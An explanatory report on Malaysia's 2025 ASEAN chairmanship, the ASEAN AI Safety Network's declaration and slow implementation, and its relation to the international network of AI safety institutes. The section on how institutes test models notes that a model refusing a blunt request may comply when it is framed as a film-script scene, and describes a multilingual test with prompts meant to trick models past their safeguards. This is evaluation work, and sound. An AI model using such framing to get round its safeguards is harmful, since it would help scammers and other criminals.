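# Malaysia's 2025 ASEAN chairmanship and the ASEAN AI Safety Network

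## How Malaysia brought an AI safety network onto ASEAN's agenda

The ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe for short, is a planned body for cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) safety in Southeast Asia. The leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a declaration to establish it on 26 October 2025, at a summit in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had proposed the network and is to host its secretariat. The declaration is voluntary and non-binding. It did not create a working organisation, and in July 2026 ASEAN's Secretary-General still spoke of the network's formal establishment as a future event.

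### How ASEAN takes decisions

ASEAN was founded in 1967. It had ten member states for most of 2025, until Timor-Leste joined as the eleventh on the day the leaders adopted the declaration. Its members have a combined population of some 700 million and differ widely in wealth and technology. *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* (Yeoh and Tan, 2025) contrasts Singapore, a regular leader in rankings of government readiness for AI, with Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia, which are still working on digitalisation and internet connectivity.

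Unlike the European Union, ASEAN has no parliament or commission that can make law for its members. Its governments decide by consultation and consensus, as the ASEAN Charter, its governing treaty, requires. In practice a text goes forward when no member objects, so one unwilling government can delay or weaken it. This tends to favour voluntary instruments, which a government with no AI law and few specialists can accept without much difficulty.

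ASEAN's chair rotates among its members each calendar year. The chair hosts the summits, picks a theme (Malaysia's was "Inclusivity and Sustainability") and proposes projects for the others to back. *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks* (2025), by the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, said Malaysia could use the position to guide the discussion of AI safety and set its agenda, though it would have to work around regional differences. The chair has only a year, cannot commit the other members to anything, and does not preside over every meeting. According to ASEAN's joint media statement (2025), Thailand's digital minister chaired the January 2025 meeting at which Malaysia needed its first approval, with Viet Nam's minister as vice-chair.

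A digital project normally starts among officials, which for AI means the Working Group on AI Governance and, above it, the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting. They prepare matters for the yearly ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting, which *Vietnam strengthens digital cooperation at ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting* (VietNamNet, 2025) describes as ASEAN's highest mechanism for digital cooperation. Because digital policy is part of ASEAN's economic work, a text meant for the leaders also goes before the ministers who oversee that work, the ASEAN Economic Community Council, and the leaders then adopt it at a summit. The network's declaration passed through the digital ministers, the Council and the leaders in a little over nine months.

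### The existing guides and the gap they left

ASEAN already had guidance on AI, none of it binding on governments. In February 2024 it adopted the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which tries to balance the economic benefits of AI against its risks. ASEAN Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn called the guide a baseline standard for the region in *Special Address* (Kao, 2025). In January 2025 ASEAN's digital ministers added an expanded guide on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, with policy recommendations for governments. According to Kao, they also approved an ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, which gives member states practical tools for putting responsible AI into effect.

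Safety was also part of the officials' remit before any network existed. In ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), the ministers agreed to widen the working group's responsibilities to cover AI policy, governance, safety, laws, regulations and standards. But a committee of national officials is better suited to agreeing on guidance than to doing research, training regulators or examining AI systems, work that needs dedicated specialists.

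Several governments elsewhere had given such work to an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. ISIS Malaysia doubted that this would suit most of Southeast Asia. Many ASEAN members lack the research facilities, expertise and regulatory frameworks for tasks such as auditing a company's proprietary algorithms, so a shared network might be more practical than separate national institutes. The Tech for Good Institute likewise finds in *The Balancing Act* that technical AI safety capability in the region remains limited, despite much policy activity.

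Yeoh and Tan also based their case for cooperation on harms that cross borders. Their main example was the scam compounds of Myanmar and Cambodia, which have adopted AI to automate their work. They put losses from the scams at $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023, and cited an estimate that more than 200,000 people had been trafficked into the compounds and forced to work there. They argued that cooperation on training, incident monitoring and data sharing would make AI safer in every member state and give the region one voice in a debate that richer countries usually conduct among themselves. Brookings's *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way* likewise names the United States, Europe and China as the dominant voices.

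The case for a common voice is stronger than the case based on scams. The loss figures are for all the scams and do not show how much AI contributed, and ASEAN already had a working group on online scams and a regional computer emergency response team. A safety network would have to add something to these, most plausibly technical knowledge about how criminals use AI models. It also matters that Yeoh, who was making the argument, works at the Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which ran the feasibility study for the network.

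### From Bangkok to the Kuala Lumpur summit

Ministers considered the proposal in Bangkok on 16 and 17 January 2025. When the meeting closed, Malaysia's Ministry of Digital announced in *ADGMIN 2025* (2025) that the ministers had endorsed five projects for Malaysia to champion that year. The network, listed first, was to support AI safety research, promote responsible development and adoption of AI in the public and private sectors, and encourage members to make their approaches to AI safety compatible. The other projects were a guide to sustainable data centres, a framework for cross-border cloud computing, courses for 5G workers and a regional cybersecurity strategy.

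The evidence for this endorsement comes from the Malaysian side. The ministers' published joint statement welcomes the working group and the expanded guide, but neither it nor the Bangkok Digital Declaration names the network. *Malaysia seeks to lead Asean digital space* (2025), published in The Star a few days later, relied on Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo. There is little reason to doubt the account, since ASEAN's leaders and foreign ministers both acknowledged the work later in the year. The digital ministers endorsed the network as a project in January, which allowed Malaysia to draft a declaration and consult the other members on it, but the network's design was still open.

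Malaysia then tied the project to its chairmanship by including the network's declaration in its 18 Priority Economic Deliverables, a list of results it wanted ASEAN to achieve during the year. ASEAN's economic ministers adopted the list in February 2025, according to Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI (2025). They were directly responsible for only some of it, and counted nine deliverables as their own in the joint statement from their September meeting, ASEAN's *JMS of 57th AEM Meeting* (2025). The network came up through the digital ministers, but being on the list gave it a deadline because Malaysia reported progress on all 18 deliverables to the leaders. It also meant that success in 2025 was defined as a declaration, which leaders could adopt at a summit, while a functioning network could come afterwards.

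Also in February, the government began looking for a consultancy to study whether and how the network could work. The study fell to the Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, part of a worldwide group of technology policy centres linked to the World Economic Forum. Its host is MyDIGITAL Corporation, an agency under the Ministry of Digital. In MyDIGITAL's *Request for Information (RFI)*, the agency asked for recommendations on the network's structure, scope, governance, costs, funding and operations. Consultants had until 21 February to register and until noon on 28 February to submit an initial workplan. The study itself was to cover:

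- the present situation in the region and the organisations with a stake in it;
- legal and regulatory questions;
- an operating model, with the technical infrastructure and resources it would need;
- how the network could sustain itself, and its likely impact.

Four workshops were to accompany the research, covering in turn AI safety frameworks in ASEAN, the network's institutional design, training needs and international partnerships.

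The timing was a little odd for a feasibility study, because the digital ministers had endorsed the project and Malaysia had made the declaration a priority for the year before the consultants could start. The study could still influence the network's form and cost, but a finding that the network was not viable would have been awkward for everyone involved. ISIS Malaysia, writing that same month, recommended a slower approach, with a first phase to settle definitions, guidelines and risk assessment, a second for training and pilot projects, and only then a lasting network including groups outside government. It also warned that Malaysia's National AI Office, which had opened only in December 2024, needed to strengthen its work at home before it could credibly lead a regional effort.

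In *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), MyDIGITAL later described the feasibility study and the consultation with member states as extensive. Searches found no published report from the study. Without one, outsiders cannot tell what the consultants concluded about funding, which governments asked for changes, or how far the final declaration followed their advice.

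ASEAN's leaders first took up the project together at their 46th summit, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 May. In the chairman's statement, released through Malaysia's national news agency (ASEAN, 2025), they "noted the ongoing development" of the declaration and commended Malaysia's leadership. "Noted" is about the least committal verb in diplomatic texts. The statement described the network more ambitiously, as the world's first regional initiative of its type, which would institutionalise regional principles of AI safety, ethics and governance. The foreign ministers also used "noted" in their communiqué of 9 July (ASEAN, 2025).

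Both documents also describe a lot of other AI work during Malaysia's year. In February the defence ministers had adopted a joint statement in Penang on cooperation on AI in defence. The foreign ministers expressed concern about autonomous weapons and called for continued talks towards a legally binding instrument on them, which goes further than anything ASEAN proposed for civilian AI. They also looked forward to a declaration on the safe use of social media and supported AI training for workers. Different ministers handled these subjects, and the safety network did not bring them together.

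Malaysia brought the subject to a larger public at the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit on 12 and 13 August, where it promoted its own AI industry alongside AI safety. The event was a conference and trade show rather than a meeting of ASEAN leaders. The organisers expected more than 1,500 delegates and over 150 exhibitors, with support from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Grab, according to the announcement carried by ASEAN (2025). Kao told the opening session that the declaration was on course for adoption at the October summit, and that he looked forward to the network's formal establishment by early 2026. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim used the event to launch ILMU, an AI model that YTL AI Labs had developed with Universiti Malaya, as reported in The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025).

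American technology companies were able to present their views at the same event. *USABC Workshop on ASEAN's AI Safety Ecosystem* (InDiplomacy, 2025) describes a session that the US-ASEAN Business Council held for members of the Working Group on AI Governance and officials from eight government agencies. Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Salesforce and Qualcomm supported it. MyDIGITAL's chief executive gave one of the keynote speeches, and Yeoh sat on the closing panel. The workshop brought together the people preparing the network and firms that would have an interest in its work, but there is no public record of whether the firms' views altered the declaration.

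The declaration on the AI safety network reached the ASEAN Economic Community Council on 24 October. Ministers from the ten member states attended, with Timor-Leste as an observer. According to the talking points in MITI's *Media Press Briefing/Press Conference of the 26th AEC Council Meeting* (2025), the ministers endorsed it for the leaders to adopt, along with declarations on minerals, tourism, and food, agriculture and forestry. The leaders adopted the network declaration two days later at the 47th summit.

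The leaders gave the declaration one sentence in a 33-page chairman's statement (ASEAN, 2025). The paragraph on AI begins with the economic and social opportunities and the need to pursue them in a "safe, ethical, and inclusive manner". The leaders then affirmed the central role of the two existing guides and the coordinating role of the digital senior officials and the working group. After that, they recorded that they had adopted the declaration "to further advance ASEAN's coordinated strategies on AI safety". The statement omitted May's language about being first in the world. It placed the network alongside guides and committees that governments had already accepted, which probably made it easier for all of them to agree.

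The leaders gave more attention to other digital business. They welcomed the substantial conclusion of talks on the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a set of common rules for digital trade that they expected to sign in 2026. Malaysia's Ministry of Digital had cited a projection that the agreement could double the region's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030. The leaders also welcomed a framework for semiconductor supply chains. They counted 12 of Malaysia's 18 deliverables as complete and expected the other six by the end of the year. The safety declaration passed quickly partly because it asked governments to cooperate voluntarily, whereas they still had to finish negotiating the common rules for digital trade.

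On 28 October the Ministry of Digital and the World Economic Forum presented the network to more than 400 delegates at a conference in Kuala Lumpur. They also announced a white paper on energy-efficient AI, as MyDIGITAL reported in *Malaysia and WEF Drive ASEAN's Next Leap in AI Governance* (2025). Malaysia had its declaration, but the detailed arrangements for running the network still had to go back to the digital ministers. The US-ASEAN Business Council, in *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025), expected Malaysia to present them in January 2026, when the Philippines would hold the chair.

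## What the declaration creates and how far it has been carried out

ASEAN's leaders agreed on the network's purpose when they adopted the declaration, but left the digital ministers to work out how it would run and who would pay for it. Malaysia, as the lead proponent, was to draft a formal proposal for the ministers' meeting, so the network needed a second decision before it could open.

### What the leaders agreed

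ASEAN's (2025) declaration begins with the members' shared interest in AI's potential and in limiting its risks. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, writes in its summary, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, that the leaders were concerned about misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and the member states' uneven technical capacity. Uneven capacity differs from the other problems because it concerns governments' ability to deal with AI rather than what people do with it, and it explains much of the network's design.

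The network's functions are to share knowledge, coordinate research, encourage cooperation between disciplines and support national and regional safeguards. In practice, this could mean a course for Cambodian regulators on how to question a bank about its AI systems, a joint study by Thai and Indonesian universities on AI-generated misinformation, or a template rule that ministries adapt to their own country's laws. CADE's summary gives no indication that the network may inspect a company, demand information from it or order it to withdraw a product.

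The network is to support two existing groups of officials, the digital senior officials' meeting and the Working Group on AI Governance. In January 2026, the digital ministers made its subordinate role clearer in ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), which has the working group lead cooperation on AI and mentions the network as an example of a supporting mechanism. So if the network's staff concluded that one member's safeguards were inadequate, they could report this to the officials above them, but those officials would include the member's own, who would have to agree to any joint response.

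The same paragraph of the Hanoi declaration covers safety along with sharing advice on AI infrastructure, finding uses for AI and setting up sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. A small secretariat could easily spend its first years on these other tasks, which every government is likely to welcome.

The leaders also opened the network's work to other ASEAN bodies, dialogue partners (countries and blocs with a formal standing relationship to ASEAN), universities, companies and civil society groups. CADE may be optimistic in reading this as making civil society a partner in governing the network. Two days after the summit, MyDIGITAL's list of expected partners included dialogue partners, international organisations, industry leaders and academia, but not civil society. The US-ASEAN Business Council described a plan for a Governing Council of ASEAN senior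 officials to give the network strategic direction. Under this arrangement, outside groups might well contribute to projects and events without a vote.

The declaration is non-binding and participation is voluntary, out of respect for national sovereignty. The leaders encourage members to align their practice with regional principles and international standards, but each government decides whether to send experts, share information about an incident or follow the network's advice.

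Timor-Leste joined ASEAN on the day the leaders adopted the declaration, and its position under the declaration is slightly unclear. The AI declaration refers only to "the Member States". In a declaration on money laundering from the same day, ASEAN (2025) lists ten countries by name, without Timor-Leste. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, also lists ten implementing states for the AI declaration. But in the chairman's statement issued after the summit, ASEAN (2025) welcomes Timor-Leste's full participation in all ASEAN meetings and mechanisms and encourages it to accede to existing instruments. Timor-Leste can therefore probably take part in the network like any other member. Since the declaration is non-binding, whether Timor-Leste counts as an original adopter makes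 little practical difference.

The ministers have a considerable share of the work, since an operating framework has to specify who appoints the network's director, how many staff the secretariat has, what those staff may do without first asking the senior officials, and how they handle confidential information from companies or police.

The leaders also wanted a sustainable way to fund the network. Under the ASEAN Charter, members contribute equally to the ASEAN Secretariat's budget, so Laos pays as much as Singapore. Equal shares for the network would limit its budget to what the poorest members could accept. If Malaysia paid for most of it, the network could start sooner, but other governments might see it as a Malaysian agency. Foreign governments and technology companies could also contribute, but would probably expect some influence over its priorities.

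### How the network might deal with a deepfake scam

Fraud is among the risks that concerned the leaders, so a scam is a fair test of the design. A gang in Cambodia could clone the voice of a bank manager in Malaysia and call the bank's customers to persuade them to transfer their savings. The victims and their accounts would be in a different member state from the callers and their computers.

The bank or the Malaysian police would probably notice first. If Malaysia chose to share what it knew, the network could send the other members a technical description of how the gang faked the voice, which signs give it away and which detection tools had worked. It could ask university researchers whether the same tools work on Khmer or Thai speech. It could also train police and bank staff and pass the lessons to the Working Group on AI Governance for use in regional guidance, though all of this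 would help more with future scams than with this one.

ASEAN already has other bodies for the more urgent exchanges. According to the joint statement from the digital ministers' meeting in Hanoi (ASEAN, 2026), every member state has joined the regional computer emergency response team's information-sharing platform, in use since May 2025. The ministers also called for collective action through the working group on online scams and welcomed a guide to help governments and telecommunications regulators deal with scam calls and text messages. The network would need to supply these bodies with knowledge about AI rather than set up a parallel channel. The ministers seem to have had this in mind, because they spoke of the network complementing other regional initiatives.

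Only national authorities could act against the gang itself. Malaysia could freeze the accounts that received the money and have telephone companies block the numbers. Cambodian police would have to raid the building, seize the computers and make arrests, and prosecutors in the two countries would need to arrange the transfer of evidence or suspects. If the gang had used a commercial voice-cloning service, a court or regulator with authority over that company would have to compel it to hand over its records. The network could put the right officials in touch, but it could not make Cambodia act, or even make Malaysia disclose the case.

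### The proposal due in Hanoi

Malaysia's timetable depended on quick approval. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in October 2025 that the Kuala Lumpur office should begin operating in early 2026, according to The Sun's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*. The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL by 2026* (2025) reported the same forecast. The US-ASEAN Business Council said the headquarters would open once the digital ministers had endorsed Malaysia's detailed proposal at their meeting on 15 and 16 January.

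The ministers met in Hanoi on those dates and said in their joint statement that the adoption of the declaration showed members' commitment "to operationalise the Network" alongside the working group. The statement does not mention a proposal from Malaysia, an operating plan or a budget for the network. The ministers endorsed 17 projects for the year without listing them, so one might concern the network. They also welcomed new terms of reference for ASEAN's fund for digital projects, which had already supported a dialogue on AI between governments and companies, but they announced no money from it for the network.

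Gobind said the next day that the digital ministers had endorsed the declaration in the form the leaders had adopted, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). This was a smaller step than Malaysia had planned for Hanoi. The leaders, who outrank the digital ministers, had already adopted the text, and Malaysia had been talking about a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur since October. The public evidence suggests that the Hanoi meeting confirmed the project without approving an operating plan or budget, although the ministers may have settled more in private.

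Official statements have been inconsistent about whether the network has been established. Elsewhere in the January statement, the ministers called it "newly established". But on 18 July, Kao (2026) said in Shanghai, in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, that the network "will be formally established within this year". The simplest explanation is that the declaration made the network an agreed ASEAN project, but it had yet to be set up as a working body. Kao did not give a reason for the delay in the Shanghai remarks.

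Searches up to 5 December 2026 found no report of a launch, a director, staff, an approved budget or any published work. The searches may have missed some progress, because a few officials could be working on the network inside a Malaysian agency without press coverage, and ASEAN ministers can approve documents between their meetings. But Malaysia would probably want to publicise a launch, as it publicised the earlier stages of the project.

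AI remained on ASEAN's agenda during this time, but the focus was mainly on other aspects of it. In Manila that month, Malaysia called for closer work between ASEAN and China on AI governance and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). The Philippines, as chair for 2026, was preparing a leaders' declaration and action plan on AI for small businesses, which Kao expected the leaders to adopt at their November summit.

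The digital ministers are due to meet next in Bandar Seri Begawan, the capital of Brunei, in January 2027. If they approve an operating plan there, they will do so a year later than Malaysia intended. The delay matters because Kao described the network as a way to carry out the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap, which runs from 2025 to 2030, and almost two of those six years have passed.

### Whether a voluntary network can make a difference

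One objection to the network's design is that governments that take AI safety seriously can already exchange advice, those that do not can ignore the network, and a secretariat without assured funds has little to offer either group. In February 2025, before the declaration, ISIS Malaysia warned that if members adopted safety practices unevenly, for instance on transparency or data privacy, the network could alienate key contributors and lose credibility. Voluntary participation makes uneven adoption likely, because the governments with the weakest rules are under no pressure to change them.

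In the Shanghai speech, Secretary-General Kao repeated the message of a government dialogue on AI in Geneva earlier that month, that success would depend on concrete actions as well as the principles governments adopted. The network can also be judged by that standard, and so far it has produced a statement of principles and some plans.

The main reply to the objection is that ASEAN decides by consensus. A network with the power to inspect AI companies or penalise governments would have placed the same obligations on Laos as on Singapore, despite their unequal capacity, and either could have blocked it. ISIS Malaysia argued for a phased start largely because of such differences. MyDIGITAL likewise described the network's collaborative approach as a way for countries at different stages to take part.

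The digital ministers have handled other AI policy similarly. In Hanoi they noted recommendations from their dialogue with industry and described them as adaptable guidance that each government could choose from according to its priorities and readiness. A government that would have blocked a binding text may still send its officials on a course, and any later regulation will need officials who understand AI systems.

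This is a good defence of the network's lack of enforcement powers, but a weaker one of its missing budget and operating plan, since a voluntary body can have both. The regional computer emergency response team, which Malaysia coordinates, also exists to exchange information and train people, yet it had every member on a working platform by the time of the Hanoi meeting. That team has a narrow task and a system for doing it, while the safety network has a much broader remit and, as far as the public record shows, no agreed first task.

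ASEAN can also make binding agreements when its members want them. At the October 2025 summit, the leaders welcomed the signing of ASEAN's first legally binding instrument on competition. The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which members signed on 14 November 2026 after negotiations that began in 2023, is also binding. It covers AI, but that does not give Southeast Asia binding rules on AI safety. Before the signing, Kao described the agreement as providing for cooperation on emerging technologies, particularly AI, and preparing the way for later regulation. A legal duty to cooperate leaves governments a lot of freedom in how they do it, and is less demanding than a duty to test an AI model before release or to report an accident.

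The agreement could still help the network. MyDIGITAL linked the two in October 2025, when it said the network would help members cooperate on safe and secure AI systems in line with the agreement. A digital ministry that wants to send staff to Kuala Lumpur or contribute to the secretariat's costs would then have a treaty commitment to show its finance ministry.

Vietnam has gone further on its own. Its AI law, in force since March 2026, sorts AI systems by risk and places legal duties on the organisations that develop, supply or use them. Vietnamese authorities can enforce those duties against companies operating in the country, which no ASEAN body could do. Vietnam also did not need ten other governments to agree first. But the law's practical reach is mostly national. It would give Vietnamese police no authority over a scam compound in Cambodia, and companies may face requirements in Vietnam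 that are much lighter or absent elsewhere in the region.

Other members will want to know how the law works in practice, what it costs companies and which parts a smaller administration could manage. The network could collect and share this information without any legal powers, but it would need a few people who know the subject and a budget to pay them.

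## How the network relates to the international network of AI safety institutes

ASEAN AI Safe would need people who can test AI models, and most of those in government work for national AI safety institutes. Ten governments and blocs with such bodies cooperate through an international network they launched in 2024. Singapore is the only ASEAN member in the network. Searches found no document that makes ASEAN AI Safe a member or observer of the network, or that formally links the two in any other way.

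### What an AI safety institute does

An institute first needs access to a model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Other models run only on the developer's servers. An institute can test the public version of these models, but it needs the developer's consent to examine one before release or without its usual safeguards. The American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their models in August 2024.

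Suppose Singapore's institute wanted to know whether a model would help a criminal write scam messages in Malay. Its staff would collect a few hundred requests a scammer might make, decide what counts as a harmful answer, give the requests to the model and grade the replies. Small choices in the test can change the result. A model that refuses a blunt request may comply when the same request is presented as a scene in a film script, so a reassuring score sometimes means only that the testers did not try hard enough. Evaluators call the work of drawing out what a model can really do "elicitation".

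The institutes finished their first joint guidance on these problems in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, meant for independent evaluators outside government, explains how to choose a test that fits the question, keep settings and scoring comparable, improve elicitation and keep logs that help trace errors.

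The last step is reporting, when an institute decides how much to publish. Canada's institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive material such as data on biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing that material could help attackers, and could also spoil the test because developers might train later models on the questions. An institute can usually only advise, so the developer or a regulator has to act on any serious fault it finds.

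In 2024, Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute. The centre's contribution to the joint work in 2026 was a paper on testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. A bank's chatbot, for instance, combines a model with the bank's documents, customer records and filters, and it might leak an account balance even if the model had passed every test on its own. The paper discusses how to build realistic test conditions and how to combine fixed rules, AI graders and human graders. UK AISI had reported in an earlier post that the institutes agreed such systems need testing but had not settled on how to do it.

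This work is probably more useful to most of Southeast Asia than research on the most advanced models. Few governments or companies in the region will train such a model, but many will buy one and connect it to the systems of a hospital, bank or tax office.

### The international network and its members

The international network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and attributed it to long-term priorities and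 the pace of AI development.

The new name omits "safety" and describes the narrower, more technical purpose of developing common ways to measure what advanced AI can do. Governments that disagree about regulation may find this easier to support. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) said that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American member, would use the international network's discussions to advocate for American interests as well as for sound measurement.

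The members often meet alongside large research conferences, as they did in San Diego and then in Seoul in 2026. They plan further guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Some members also work in pairs. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026 with 30 researchers, engineers and others, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. The Korean side presented its work on red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for models that handle images or sound as well as text.

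| | International network of institutes | ASEAN AI Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine countries and the European Union | Open to all eleven ASEAN members |
| Mandate | Improve and align methods for evaluating advanced AI | Share knowledge, coordinate research and support national and regional safeguards |
| Technical staff | Work for the member institutes | No appointments announced |
| Access to models | Through the institutes' agreements with developers, or by downloading published weights | No arrangements announced |
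| Funding | Each government pays for its own institute | No budget announced |
| Output | Guidance, joint tests and research papers | No technical work by 5 December 2026 |

The international network can do a lot without a large central office because its members already have laboratories. The British government put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its institute in 2023. Singapore's centre opened in 2022 with S$50 million for research on digital trust, a field much wider than AI safety. ASEAN AI Safe has one such member, Singapore, and ten others with less to contribute, so its secretariat would have to do more of the technical work or find someone else to do it.

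ASEAN Secretary-General Kao came closest to connecting the two bodies in the August 2025 speech in Kuala Lumpur, saying that ASEAN AI Safe "aligns with global calls for an international network" on AI safety risks. The reference to "calls" was slightly out of date, since the international network was already nine months old. Kao described common aims but did not say that ASEAN had applied to join, and the British lists of members from December 2025 and 2026 include neither ASEAN nor its network.

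A regional bloc can in principle join the international network, as the European Union has. But the EU brings an AI Office with staff and legal powers over developers, while ASEAN AI Safe would currently have little to offer the other members.

Informal cooperation would be easier. Besides Singapore, the international network has nine members, and seven of them are ASEAN dialogue partners: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. ASEAN's leaders have already opened their network's work to dialogue partners, so a British or Korean evaluator could teach a course in Kuala Lumpur without a new agreement between the two networks. Singapore could also pass on methods it helped write, and its 2027 ASEAN chairmanship is a good occasion to do so. It might not be able to share confidential results or a company's unreleased model.

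### A joint test in ten languages

Singapore's institute led a joint test in 2025 of how well AI models' safeguards work in different languages. Teams from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The joint report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, covers two large language models (LLMs) with published weights. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

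The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some asked for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy breaches or misuse of intellectual property, and others tried to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. Both an AI model and human reviewers then graded the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied. This is a problem for anyone hoping to test cheaply, because a grader that misreads Malay could pass an unsafe model or fail a safe one.

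Malay was the only language native to Southeast Asia in the test. The test also covered only two models, and developers replace models quickly. Translation is another weakness, because a translated prompt still describes a danger first imagined in another language. It might miss a scammer in Phnom Penh who poses as a particular Cambodian bank or uses a form of address that makes an older person reluctant to hang up. The participants recommended translations better suited to local culture, clearer instructions for human graders and stricter checks on the AI grader.

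ASEAN AI Safe could help fill this gap. Its members have at least eight other national languages, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Tetum, and large developers have little commercial reason to test their models thoroughly in these languages. Universities and police forces in those countries could write prompts based on real cases and find reviewers who would notice dangerous or odd answers.

The work is manageable. The 2025 exercise used roughly 600 to 700 prompts for each language. Giving that many prompts to two models would produce about 1,300 answers per language, which one reviewer could grade in a little over a working week at two minutes each. A second reviewer would have to grade at least some of the same answers to measure how often people disagree. Reviewing all eight languages would take two to four person-months, depending on how many answers the second reviewer graded, not counting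 translation and training.

The network would also need a few engineers to run the models and check the AI grader, money for computing, and rules on who may see prompts that elicit unsafe responses. It could start with models whose weights are public, to avoid negotiating with companies. Singapore's institute has the experience to supervise a first round, but another government would have to request its help and someone would have to fund the work.

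### Offers from Japan, Australia and the United States

Japan has done the most to connect its help to ASEAN's bodies. On 26 October 2025, the day ASEAN's leaders adopted the network's declaration, Japan proposed an AI Co-Creation Initiative with ASEAN. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the initiative includes cooperation on AI strategies and laws, training, AI security and joint projects on social problems.

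ASEAN and Japan went into more detail in January 2026, in their digital ministers' *Joint Statement on Promoting Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It names the ASEAN AI Safety Network as one channel for cooperation on safety and mentions a Partnership Programme for the network, which focuses on training and other capacity building. But it assigns cooperation on testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods to the Working Group on AI Governance, partly through a separate ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing. The ministers evidently did not see the network as ASEAN's only technical body, and they may not have expected it to test models. Malaysia's digital minister likewise put capacity building first in The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

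Japan and ASEAN then launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership at their summit in Manila on 17 November 2026. It aims to find ways to deal with new vulnerabilities that come with the rapid development of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026), which relied on Japan's foreign ministry. The article does not give a budget or mention ASEAN AI Safe, and neither does 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026), which is based on a summary from the Japanese prime minister's office. According to the second article, the ASEAN leaders praised the older Co-Creation Initiative by name, perhaps because they had seen some of its work.

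Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had announced a digital cooperation package with ASEAN the day before. The package is meant to develop AI safety standards, reduce regulatory and technical barriers to digital trade and train workers. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) reports that Albanese said little about funding or implementation, and it does not mention ASEAN AI Safe. The Australian government plans to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would require AI companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and to maintain security controls throughout development. If the bill passes, Australian officials could show their ASEAN counterparts how a government obtains access to models by law, which would be more useful to them than another set of principles.

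The American offer was larger and had less to do with safety. *ASEAN's AI glitch*, Quijano's (2026) column in the Philippine newspaper the Daily Tribune, reports that Donald Trump announced more than $85 million to expand access to "trusted" AI partners, along with a "super intelligence accelerator". The money is for the whole Indo-Pacific, and the column does not mention any of it going to ASEAN AI Safe. At the first US-ASEAN ministerial conference on AI, ministers and industry leaders also considered how the American AI Exports Program, which promotes American technology abroad, could support ASEAN members as they develop AI policy (VOV World, *US, ASEAN hold first ministry-level conference on AI*).

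The initiative with China came from ASEAN's side, when Malaysia called in Manila for closer work on safeguards. The Star's summary mentions no Chinese commitment and no role for ASEAN AI Safe.

### Shared expertise and competing standards

These offers could benefit a region short of specialists. Japan can help with testing and local languages, Australia can help with legislation, and the United States has most of the leading developers. All three belong to the international network and have worked on its common guidance, so their technical advice should be fairly compatible. For example, a test of scam messages in Khmer can use the same scoring whichever government pays for it.

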